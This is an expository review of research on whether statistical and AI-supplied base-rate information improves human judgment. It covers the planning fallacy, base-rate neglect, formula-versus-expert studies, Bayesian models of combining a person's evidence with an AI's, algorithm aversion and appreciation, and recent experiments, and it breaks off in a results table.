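# Does AI-Supplied Outside-View Information Debias Human Decision Makers?

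## The outside view, base rates and what debiasing means

Taking the outside view means predicting a case's outcome from the outcomes of similar past cases. Taking the inside view means predicting it from the details of the case itself, such as a project's plan or a patient's story. Psychologists call the set of similar past cases the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in it. If 30 of the last 100 bridges in a region opened on time, an engineer predicting whether the next one will open on time can start from a base rate of 30%.

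People tend to predict from the details of the case at hand and leave out statistics about similar cases. Many institutions therefore supply statistics. Hospitals give doctors risk calculators, courts give judges scores for the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and forecasters can ask a language model for a probability. The hope is that this information will debias the people who read it, meaning that it will reduce a systematic error in their judgment. It is easier to change a judgment than to debias it, and the new judgment may be no better than the old one.

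### The planning fallacy

The distinction goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns outcomes in similar situations. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

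The error is clear in planning. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they remember missing earlier deadlines, which Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but the error often appears even where underestimating carries a penalty. Another cause is that several unlikely mishaps can together create a large risk of delay. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. If there are ten such mishaps, each independent and with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time sees only that each is unlikely. Adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays close to the old one.

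Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take, without guessing how this one might go wrong. They also proposed a five-step procedure that begins with choosing a reference class and ends with moving the intuitive estimate toward the class average. They acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

Kahneman had run into the problem himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, as he tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox, whose own guess was in that range, said that about 40% had never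 finished and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated their team slightly below average. The team talked for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. The story is more useful as an example of how people can have relevant information and not use it. Fox knew the other teams' record before anyone asked him about it, but it did not affect his own guess, or what the team did after he shared it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes such optimism to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. Knowing a case in detail, or being deeply involved in it, can keep people from seeing that other cases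 are relevant. This is a problem for designers of statistical aids, because the users are often the people most absorbed in the case.

### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than probability theory requires. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested for it with short personality sketches. They told 85 people that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

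Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, determines how far apart the two groups' answers should have been. The odds that a man is an engineer equal the odds before reading the sketch, multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. That factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels, and the odds in the engineer-heavy group should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the odds in the other. The average answers were 55% and 50%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.2.

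The participants knew how to use a base rate. When asked about a man with no description, the two groups typically answered 70% and 30%, which was exactly right. One of the five sketches, of a man named Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, yet it led both groups to disregard the base rate and typically answer 50%.

People also neglected base rates when they distrusted the evidence about an individual. In a companion experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of a student called Tom W., supposedly written by a psychologist from projective personality tests. More than 95% judged him more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education, a field that another group estimated had about three times as many students. The same graduate students thought that predictions from projective tests would be right only 23% of the time.

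The instructions in the engineer experiment included the base rate, so participants already had the outside view. This put them in roughly the same position as a doctor or judge who has just received a statistic.

Medical screening gives the standard worked case. Suppose 1% of the women who attend a breast-cancer screening have the disease. The mammogram has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of the cancers, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 99 test positive as well. A woman with a positive result is therefore one of 107, of whom 8 are ill:

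P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

With the same test but a prevalence of 30%, the answer would be about 77%. Physicians often get this wrong, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), and one common mistake is to give the sensitivity, 80%, as the answer. One proposed remedy is to count women, as above, instead of multiplying percentages.

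Researchers dispute how general the error is. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) recounts that Koehler contested its universality in 1996, and that Stengård and colleagues tested it in 2022 on a much wider range of problems than the usual ones, which have low base rates. People also show an opposite pattern, conservatism, in which they revise the starting probability too little when they get new evidence. An aid that pulls everyone toward the base rate will help people who neglect it, but could worsen the judgments of people who already revise too little.

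### Formulas against experts

The case for statistical aids rests largely on a long series of studies comparing experts with formulas. In the earliest, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He used a crude method, counting how many of 21 factors favored each parolee's success. Prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail.

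In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared people's predictions with a formula's. He found 16 to 20, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well or better in all but one. Most of the studies concerned success in training or school, relapse into crime, or recovery from serious mental illness. In one, university counselors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading a thick file on them. An equation using only high-school rank and an aptitude test score did about as well as the counselors for women and somewhat better for men.

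*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a later and much larger meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. It compared predictions that experts made in their heads with "mechanical" ones, which follow a fixed rule and come out the same every time. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports from the same data that, of 136 studies, 64 clearly favored the formula, 64 were close to a tie and 8 clearly favored the expert. A clear win meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most studies the experts had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never used more data than the experts had. Experience and professional training made little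 or no difference.

All of these numbers compare a formula with a person. They do not measure how well a person decides after reading the formula's answer, which is how most institutions use such tools. A formula can outperform doctors by a wide margin and still not improve their decisions if they ignore it.

Meehl's book described an early study of human judgment combined with a formula. Melton had fourteen counselors predict the first-year grades of 543 students. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula itself, though the result was only borderline significant. However, weak predictors who could consult the statistical table did as well as the good ones.

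Modern experiments with AI give similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered more than 100 of them and found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. In October 2026 the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents for the searching and coding. Across 420 papers, it found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

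Those two results are compatible. If a person gets 60 cases in 100 right, the AI gets 80 and the pair gets 72, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. A hospital that will always keep its doctors in charge cares mostly about the first comparison, while one that might let the tool decide alone needs the second. The averages are only a loose guide to any single tool, because the experiments covered very different tasks, including creative work, and their results varied widely.

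Two opposite habits can make people less accurate when they use a decision aid, or keep them from becoming more accurate. Algorithm aversion is relying less on an algorithm's advice than on equally good or worse advice from a human. Automation bias is giving automated advice too much weight, including following it when it is wrong.

### What an aid can supply

Different kinds of statistical aid require quite different work from the user. The simplest is a class frequency, such as "1% of the women at this screening have breast cancer." This is a pure outside view, and the doctor still has to combine it with the mammogram result, which is the step that participants got wrong in the engineers and lawyers study.

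An individual risk score does much of that combining. A formula takes one patient's recorded features, such as her age, family history and scan, and returns a probability. In effect, the score narrows the reference class to past patients who resemble her on those features. Narrowing has a drawback that Kahneman and Tversky noted with book sales. An author's earlier books are the natural comparison for a new book, but the new one may well sell more or fewer copies than any of them. A score also leaves the doctor unsure what to add, because adjusting for family history counts it twice if the formula already included it.

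A recommendation to take an action, such as a biopsy, depends on both a probability and a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Whether a 7.5% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy depends on how bad it is to miss a tumor and how bad it is to put a healthy woman through the procedure. A doctor can follow the recommendation without revising her own estimate of the probability, or agree with the probability and still reject the recommendation.

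Conversational advice from a language model can include any of these, along with reasons and answers to follow-up questions. It can also lack an outside view. If the model works only from the user's own account of a plan, it may just restate the inside view more fluently.

### Three tests of debiasing

Three tests apply to all these aids: whether people's estimates moved toward the truth, whether their decisions or the outcomes improved, and whether their judgment improved when they worked without the aid.

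A manager might give her project an 80% chance of finishing on time when the right figure is 40%. A forecasting tool shows her the record of similar projects, and she lowers her estimate to 60%. This halves her error, so the tool passes the first test. But if she would cancel the project only below 50%, she still goes ahead, and the tool fails the second test. If she estimates 80% again for her next project without the tool, it fails the third.

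The first test is whether people's estimates move closer to the truth. Many experiments measure how far people shift toward an algorithm's advice, but a large shift is good only if the advice was better than the person's first estimate. A single case can't show whether the advice debiases people, as Kahneman saw with his textbook, so researchers have to compare many estimates with what happened.

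People can make better decisions without making better estimates, for instance when a doctor simply follows a sound recommendation. Better decisions may still not improve outcomes if the chosen treatment does not work.

There is reason to be pessimistic about the third test. Kahneman and Tversky compared mistaken intuitions to visual illusions, which stay compelling even when a person knows about them. The 2026 meta-analysis does not settle the question, because it reports that its pooled estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. For some purposes it hardly matters whether people's own judgment improves, as long as they decide well while using the aid. It matters a good deal when the aid is missing, or when the user's job is to notice that the aid is wrong.

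## How a statistical prediction should change a judgment, and how that can go wrong

An aid can move a person's estimate too little, too far or in the wrong direction. To tell which, researchers need a standard for how far the estimate should have moved. Kahneman and Tversky offered a simple formula for quantities, such as the number of months a project will take. The standard for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, is Bayes' rule. Recent work on AI assistance uses a version of this rule that also describes people's mistakes.

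### Moving an estimate toward the class average

People tend to match their forecasts to their impressions. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of similar novels will probably predict sales in the top 5%. That would be right only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly. If his impressions were unrelated to sales, his best forecast for every book would be the average for similar novels. Impressions nearly always fall between these extremes, so his forecast should lie between the top 5% and the average, and closer to the average the less accurately his impressions predict sales.

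Kahneman and Tversky's five-step procedure makes this adjustment. Suppose a manager wants to know how long a software project will take.

1. Choose a reference class. She picks her company's past software projects.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class vary. The projects took 14 months on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. Her plan suggests 6 months.
4. Assess predictability, which is the correlation between intuitive estimates like hers and actual outcomes. It runs from 0, for no relation, to 1, for a perfect one. She puts it at 0.3.
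5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class mean + predictability × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

= 14 + 0.3 × (6 − 14) = 11.6 months

The fourth step, estimating the correlation, is the hardest because many experts have no records of past predictions and outcomes from which to calculate it. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking the expert how often she could correctly pick which of two cases would come out higher. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough substitute for the correlation, so a manager who would be right about 65% of pairs gets 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. They warned that people may overrate predictability, partly because people remember the times when a strong first impression proved correct. If the manager put the correlation at 0.8, her corrected estimate would be only 7.6 months, and most of her optimism would remain.

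The formula also assumes that people's guesses are too extreme but about right on average. Planners' guesses are usually too low because of the planning fallacy. Suppose managers at this company typically guess 8 months for projects that take 14. A guess of 6 is then only 2 months more optimistic than usual, and adjusting for that difference gives 14 + 0.3 × (6 − 8) = 13.4 months. The simple formula gives 11.6 because it treats the full 8-month gap between her guess and 14 as information about the project, including the 6 months by which managers typically underestimate.

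Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that their estimates already allow for uncertainty. To check, the analyst can ask an expert what share of similar cases impressed her more, and what share came out above her estimate. If the two shares are about equal, she has matched her forecast to her impression without allowing for uncertainty. Experts might also complain that corrected forecasts stay close to the average and almost never predict an exceptional success. That is true, but a forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional.

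A range is often more useful than a single number. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width of the range for one case is the width of the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − predictability²). If 90% of the company's projects took between 6 and 22 months, a predictability of 0.3 narrows the range only from 16 months wide to about 15. The manager should expect her project to take between about 4 and 19 months.

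### Combining a person's evidence with an AI's

Someone who consults an AI tool often already has a view of the case, and the tool gives a second opinion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from the economist David Grether to describe how people combine the two, and estimates it in an experiment with radiologists.

The model works in odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1:4. As with the engineers and lawyers, new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor. This factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the evidence turns up when the answer is yes than when it is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

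log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(person's own odds)

Here b is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence and d is the weight she gives to her own view. An ideal Bayesian, who applies Bayes' rule without error, sets both to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. Automation bias means b is larger than d, and automation neglect means b is smaller than d. Signal dependence neglect is a separate mistake, possible with any weights, in which the person treats the AI's evidence and her own as independent when they overlap.

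AI tools usually display a probability, which the user has to compare with the base rate to see how strong the evidence is. Suppose 10% of the patients at a clinic have pneumonia (odds of 1:9), and the AI gives one patient a probability of 31% (odds of 4:9). The AI's evidence has multiplied the odds by 4. A doctor who forgets the base rate might take 31% as a sign that the patient is probably fine and lower her estimate, even though the AI's evidence for pneumonia is fairly strong.

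Suppose this doctor has read the patient's X-ray herself and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or 1:4. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by 4, which gives 4:4, or 50%. This is higher than either estimate because she and the AI each found a different reason to raise the probability above 10%. If she neglects the AI's evidence by giving it half the proper weight, with b at 0.5 and d at 1, the ratio of 4 shrinks to its square root, 2, and her odds become 2:4, or 33%.

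Now suppose that she and the AI both responded to the same shadow on the same X-ray. She has already counted most of the AI's evidence, so its prediction should multiply her odds by only 1.5, from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which is a probability of 27%. If she treats the AI as an independent opinion and gives it full weight, she still arrives at 50%.

### When extra information does harm

Extra information never makes an ideal Bayesian worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of being ill and treats only those above 50%. Without an AI, she treats nobody and misses the 20 who are ill. An AI then sorts the same patients into 20 with a 60% chance of illness and 80 with a 10% chance. She treats the first group, which includes 12 ill patients and 8 healthy ones, and misses the 8 ill patients in the second. Her errors fall from 20 to 16,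 although the 8 healthy patients she treats are worse off. If the AI had put no group above 50%, she would have treated nobody and made the same 20 errors as before.

Automation neglect reduces this benefit, but in the model it can't make assistance harmful by itself. A doctor who underweights the AI's evidence moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, for example to 33% instead of 50%. If this smaller move changes her decision, the full move would have changed it too, so the change is an improvement.

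Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the case where d equals 1, meaning that the person keeps full faith in her own evidence. If she loses some of that faith, her estimate can change for no good reason. Suppose the doctor starts to doubt herself whenever an AI is present, so that d falls to 0.5, and the AI's prediction adds no information. Her odds still go from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises her estimate from 20% to 33%.

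Automation bias can do harm because the person can overshoot the right answer. If b is 1.5 and the evidence is independent, the doctor in the example ends at 67% instead of the correct 50%.

Ignoring overlap can also make her overshoot. When the right answer was 27%, her unassisted estimate of 20% was 7 points too low, and her assisted estimate of 50% was 23 points too high. It can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a large shadow on another X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%, while the AI, given the same image, returns 31%. Because 31% is above the base rate of 10%, it looks like further evidence of pneumonia, and a doctor who treats the two estimates as independent would go up to 94%. But if an AI returns only 31% for an image with such an obvious shadow, something else in the image probably counts against pneumonia, so she should have lowered her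 estimate.

This mistake amounts to treating agreement as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a penalty for the resulting loss in accuracy, which is zero when the person and the AI share no evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate if she double-counts the evidence she shares with it.

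They also show that distrust can partly make up for double-counting. In the worked case, a doctor who ignores the overlap but gives the AI only half weight reaches 33%, much closer to the right answer of 27% than the 50% she would reach with full trust. Training her to trust the AI more without addressing the overlap would make her estimate worse.

She can't tell from the two numbers alone how to combine them. Her 20% and the AI's 31% call for an answer of 50% if the evidence is independent and 27% if it overlaps as in the example. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a general result of this kind for calibrated predictors, meaning that the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases a predictor rates at 70%. Any fixed rule that turns two or more such predictions into a yes or a no will in some situations be less accurate than the worst predictor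 alone, unless it essentially always follows the same predictor. This covers averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following whoever is more confident.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and averaging may well work in a particular hospital. To know that it does, the hospital needs either evidence that the two sources are independent or records of the doctors' predictions, the AI's predictions and the outcomes for the same cases.

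### Choosing the reference class

Someone has to choose the class that a base rate comes from. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1876 that any person or event belongs to countless classes. His example was a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. The survival rate of fifty-year-old Englishmen gives one estimate of his chance of living to 61, and the survival rate of people with tuberculosis gives another. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

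The choice of reference class can matter a great deal to the person concerned. In 1991 police arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian, at New York's JFK airport for smuggling heroin. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when nobody had caught him. Prosecutors offered statistics on the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at JFK between his first and last trips. Legal scholars have debated whether this was the right reference class and, if so, why nationality and airport should define it.

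A common rule is to match past cases on every feature that affects the outcome and ignore the rest, but in practice this soon leaves too few cases. The bridge engineer's base rate, 30 out of 100, is fairly precise. If only ten of those bridges were suspension bridges and six of the ten opened on time, the narrower class is more relevant to a new suspension bridge, but ten cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to about 80%. For a new book, Kahneman and Tversky thought that a class that is neither very broad nor very narrow, such as books on the same topic, might be best.

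They also suggested predicting a different quantity. The costs of two very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects went over budget may be quite similar, because overruns depend on how realistic planners are in general.

The choice of class matters most where prediction is hardest. With a predictability of 0.3, the class average gets 70% of the weight in the corrected estimate. If the manager had compared her project only with small ones, averaging 9 months, her corrected estimate would have been 8.1 months instead of 11.6. A manager who wants a short estimate can get one by choosing a class with a low average. With a risk score, the designers make this choice when they select the past cases and the features to record, and the user may never see it.

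### The broken leg

Some critics rejected the outside view altogether. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out most medical and actuarial prediction, since every patient and every driver is unique in some way. A narrower version is right, and Meehl, who advocated prediction by formula, gave the standard example.

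Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the formula's prediction. The doctor has private information, meaning relevant facts that a person has and the algorithm lacks. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so the doctor's report doesn't repeat information the formula already used, and it is nearly decisive.

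Few facts are that strong. The formula's 90% is odds of 9:1. New evidence makes staying home more likely than going out only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out. If the professor looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay home, the odds fall to 9:2, or 82%. His colleague should lower the probability to 82% and still predict that he will go.

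Overriding a formula too often can easily lose more correct predictions than it gains from real exceptions. In a hypothetical example, a formula predicts that each of 1,000 professors will go to the movies. A colleague overrides it for 20 who have broken their legs and gains 20 correct predictions. She also overrides it for 60 who seem distracted, but distraction turns out not to affect whether they go. Of those 60, 54 go to the movies, so she is right about 6 where the formula would have been right about 54. Overall, she makes 28 fewer correct predictions than the formula.

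Cases where a person can improve on the formula by overriding it seem to be uncommon, because experts in the studies that Grove and Meehl counted rarely beat the formula despite having extra information. But those studies mostly covered routine predictions, and a person's extra facts may be worth more when the formula uses few features or when conditions have changed since its designers collected the data.

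Peng and colleagues' theorem allows the same kind of exception. A rule that normally follows one predictor can safely switch to another when the other is certain and calibrated. Being 95% sure is not enough, because predictions of 95% may be right much less often in the cases where the two predictors disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest letting either the person or the algorithm decide by default, with the other stepping in only to correct obvious errors.

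### From belief to action

A better estimate changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the person's threshold for acting. In the model, a doctor treats when the odds of illness exceed the harm of a needless treatment divided by the harm of a missed illness. If a needless treatment is two-thirds as bad as a missed illness, the threshold is odds of 2:3, or a 40% probability of illness.

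In the worked case, if the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's, she should move from 20% to 50% and treat the patient. If she gives the AI half weight, she stops at 33% and doesn't treat, so the patient gets the same care as without the AI, even though her estimate is 13 points closer to the correct one. If the evidence overlaps, she should move only from 20% to 27% and still not treat. If she ignores the overlap, she reaches 50% and treats a patient she would rightly have left untreated without the AI.

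For the software manager, the range may matter more than the corrected estimate. If she has funding for 12 months, the estimate of 11.6 months falls within it, but the range of 4 to 19 months implies a nearly even chance that the money will run out before the project is done.

Thresholds also differ between people. The median estimate from the radiology experiment was that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed illness, which implies acting above a probability of one in three. If two doctors agree that a patient has a 36% chance of being ill, one with that threshold would act and one with a threshold of 40% would not. A statistic gives neither doctor a reason to change her threshold.

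Some people have goals that the prediction does not address. A judge may accept that a young defendant is likely to reoffend and still release him because she believes the young deserve leniency. A judge who ignored the risk score might make the same decision, as might one who considered it but still put the risk below her threshold for detention. Researchers who record only decisions can't easily separate these explanations. Agarwal and colleagues asked their radiologists for both a probability and a recommendation about treatment or follow-up, which let them estimate how the radiologists weighed false positives against false negatives separately from how likely they thought a condition was.

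## Laboratory experiments on taking statistical advice

Bayes' rule gives how far an estimate should move in response to new evidence. Psychologists usually measure how far people's estimates actually move with an experiment called the judge-advisor design. A participant, the judge, makes a numerical estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be an expert, another participant or an algorithm.

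Researchers usually report the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that two cities are 300 km apart. An advisor says 400 km, and she changes her answer to 340. She has moved 40 of the 100 km toward the advisor's number, so her weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advisor, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advisor's number.

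Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice was 0.39. The usual benchmark is 0.5 when two estimates are independent and about equally good, because averaging them lets some of the errors cancel. If the cities are really 360 km apart, the woman's first guess was 60 km off and the advisor's was 40 km off, but their midpoint, 350 km, is only 10 km off. People generally stop short of the midpoint, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's.

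The description of the advisor had the clearest effect on how much weight people gave the advice. The average weight was 0.48 for advisors labelled with terms such as "expert", about 0.38 for those described neutrally, and 0.32 for those who sounded unreliable. The judge's age, gender and culture had no detectable effect. The accuracy of the advice is harder to assess because only about a third of the results included enough information to check it.

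Researchers typically count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average, and there are signs that studies finding little advice-taking went unpublished. An average of 0.39 could mean either that everyone moves 39% of the way toward the advice or that 39% of people adopt it fully and the rest ignore it.

The benchmark of 0.5 also fails for probabilities. In the pneumonia example, the doctor started at 20%, the AI's estimate was 31%, and the right answer was 50% if their evidence was independent. Reaching 50% required a weight of almost 3, so a doctor who adopted the AI's estimate would have moved much too little. If the evidence overlapped and the right answer was 27%, the correct weight was about two-thirds. We therefore can't tell from a weight of advice alone whether someone trusted an AI too much or too little.

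### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other about whether people accept advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some participants also saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate than the people, but participants who had seen it err were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person.

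*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, reports a partial remedy. People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control more than they wanted to make large corrections. A tight limit also reduces the error that a bad adjustment can introduce.

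Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used the judge-advisor design in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), giving people numerical advice on questions such as a stranger's weight or a song's place in the charts. Participants moved their estimates further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts took less of the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

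The same person could show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.45 to an algorithm's advice and 0.35 to another person's. In Logg's design, this would count as appreciation because the algorithm gets more weight than the person. But that leaves a weight of 0.55 on their own estimate, so if they had to choose between their estimate and the algorithm's, as in Dietvorst's design, they would choose their own and show aversion. Dietvorst's participants had also seen the model make mistakes, while Logg's usually had no record of the algorithm's performance.

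Whether people prefer AI to humans also depends on the type of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the decision didn't need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

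This is awkward for anyone offering an outside view, because people who believe a decision needs personalization think the particulars of the case should determine it, which is close to the inside view.

The effects also vary widely around these averages. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, about 80% of new studies under the conditions that favor AI should find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find aversion. The pooled studies cover restaurant robots, computer-written news and automated job interviews as well as forecasts and diagnoses. Many measured attitudes instead of behavior, and appreciation was stronger in those studies. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis with a similar pattern. People preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but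 showed no clear preference when they only had to evaluate it. A survey in which doctors approve of a risk calculator is therefore weak evidence that they will use it.

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Reducing aversion improves people's judgment only if the algorithm deserves more weight than they were giving it. A doctor, for instance, learns very little about whether a tool is right about her patient from hearing how many users were satisfied with it.

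### Number formats and base rates

Even someone willing to use a base rate may combine it wrongly with the other evidence. Changing the format of the numbers can help. For example, the mammogram problem is easier when the numbers are given as counts of people, called natural frequencies (8 ill women among 107 with positive results), instead of percentages.

Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled experiments on problems of this kind in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*. Presenting the problems in natural frequencies instead of probabilities raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%, so most answers were still wrong. Icon arrays, which show a small figure for every person in the group, can also reduce base-rate neglect. These formats matter most when an aid supplies only a class frequency and leaves the arithmetic to the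 user.

An AI tool can do the arithmetic itself, but its answer depends on the cases it learned from. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested what happens when those cases are unrepresentative. Forty-six people in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on symptoms that did not clearly point to any one disease. The researchers told them in words that colds are the most common human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their own.

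Each participant worked through 60 patients with each of two tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. The other was trained on data in which about nine in ten cases were dengue, as might happen if its developers had collected the data during an outbreak.

Before seeing any advice, participants rarely neglected the base rate of dengue, but they chose influenza slightly more often than a cold, although colds are far more common. Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds of answering dengue rather than a cold by about a fifth, and the odds of answering influenza rather than a cold by nearly as much. Advice from the skewed tool raised the odds of a dengue answer by more than half. As people worked with the skewed tool, they also began to answer dengue more often before seeing its advice.

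Participants' diagnoses moved toward the skewed tool's answers even though they seemed to distrust it. When a participant's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the participant switched 55% of the time with the balanced tool but only 12% of the time with the skewed one. So people can resist a tool's advice on individual cases and still adopt the base rates its advice implies.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that the balanced tool taught anyone to use base rates. A tool trained on equal numbers of colds and dengue cases contains no information about which is more common. Participants' answers moved toward the real-world order of the three diseases, but the experiment measured how often they chose each disease, not how well they combined its frequency with the symptoms. Participants also saw 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each tool, so both tools were right only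 half the time, far less often than in ordinary testing. The experiment had only 46 participants, so the result is best taken as a sign that a badly chosen reference class can spread from an AI to its users.

### Updating on an AI's recommendation

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then gave only a verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

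The AI was right for 76.3% of the faces. If a probability above 50% counts as a vote for "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, which closed a bit less than a third of the accuracy gap between them and the AI. The AI alone was more accurate than the final answers of 91% of participants.

The average combines two opposite errors. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were under, so this verdict should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 83/30, or about 2.8. The table compares how much people changed their estimates with how much an ideal Bayesian would have changed them, accepting the first estimate as given and treating the AI's evidence as independent of it.

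| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Ideal estimate after "over 21" | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% | About 7% | Moved to about 32% |
| About 45% | About 69% | Moved up by about 8 points |

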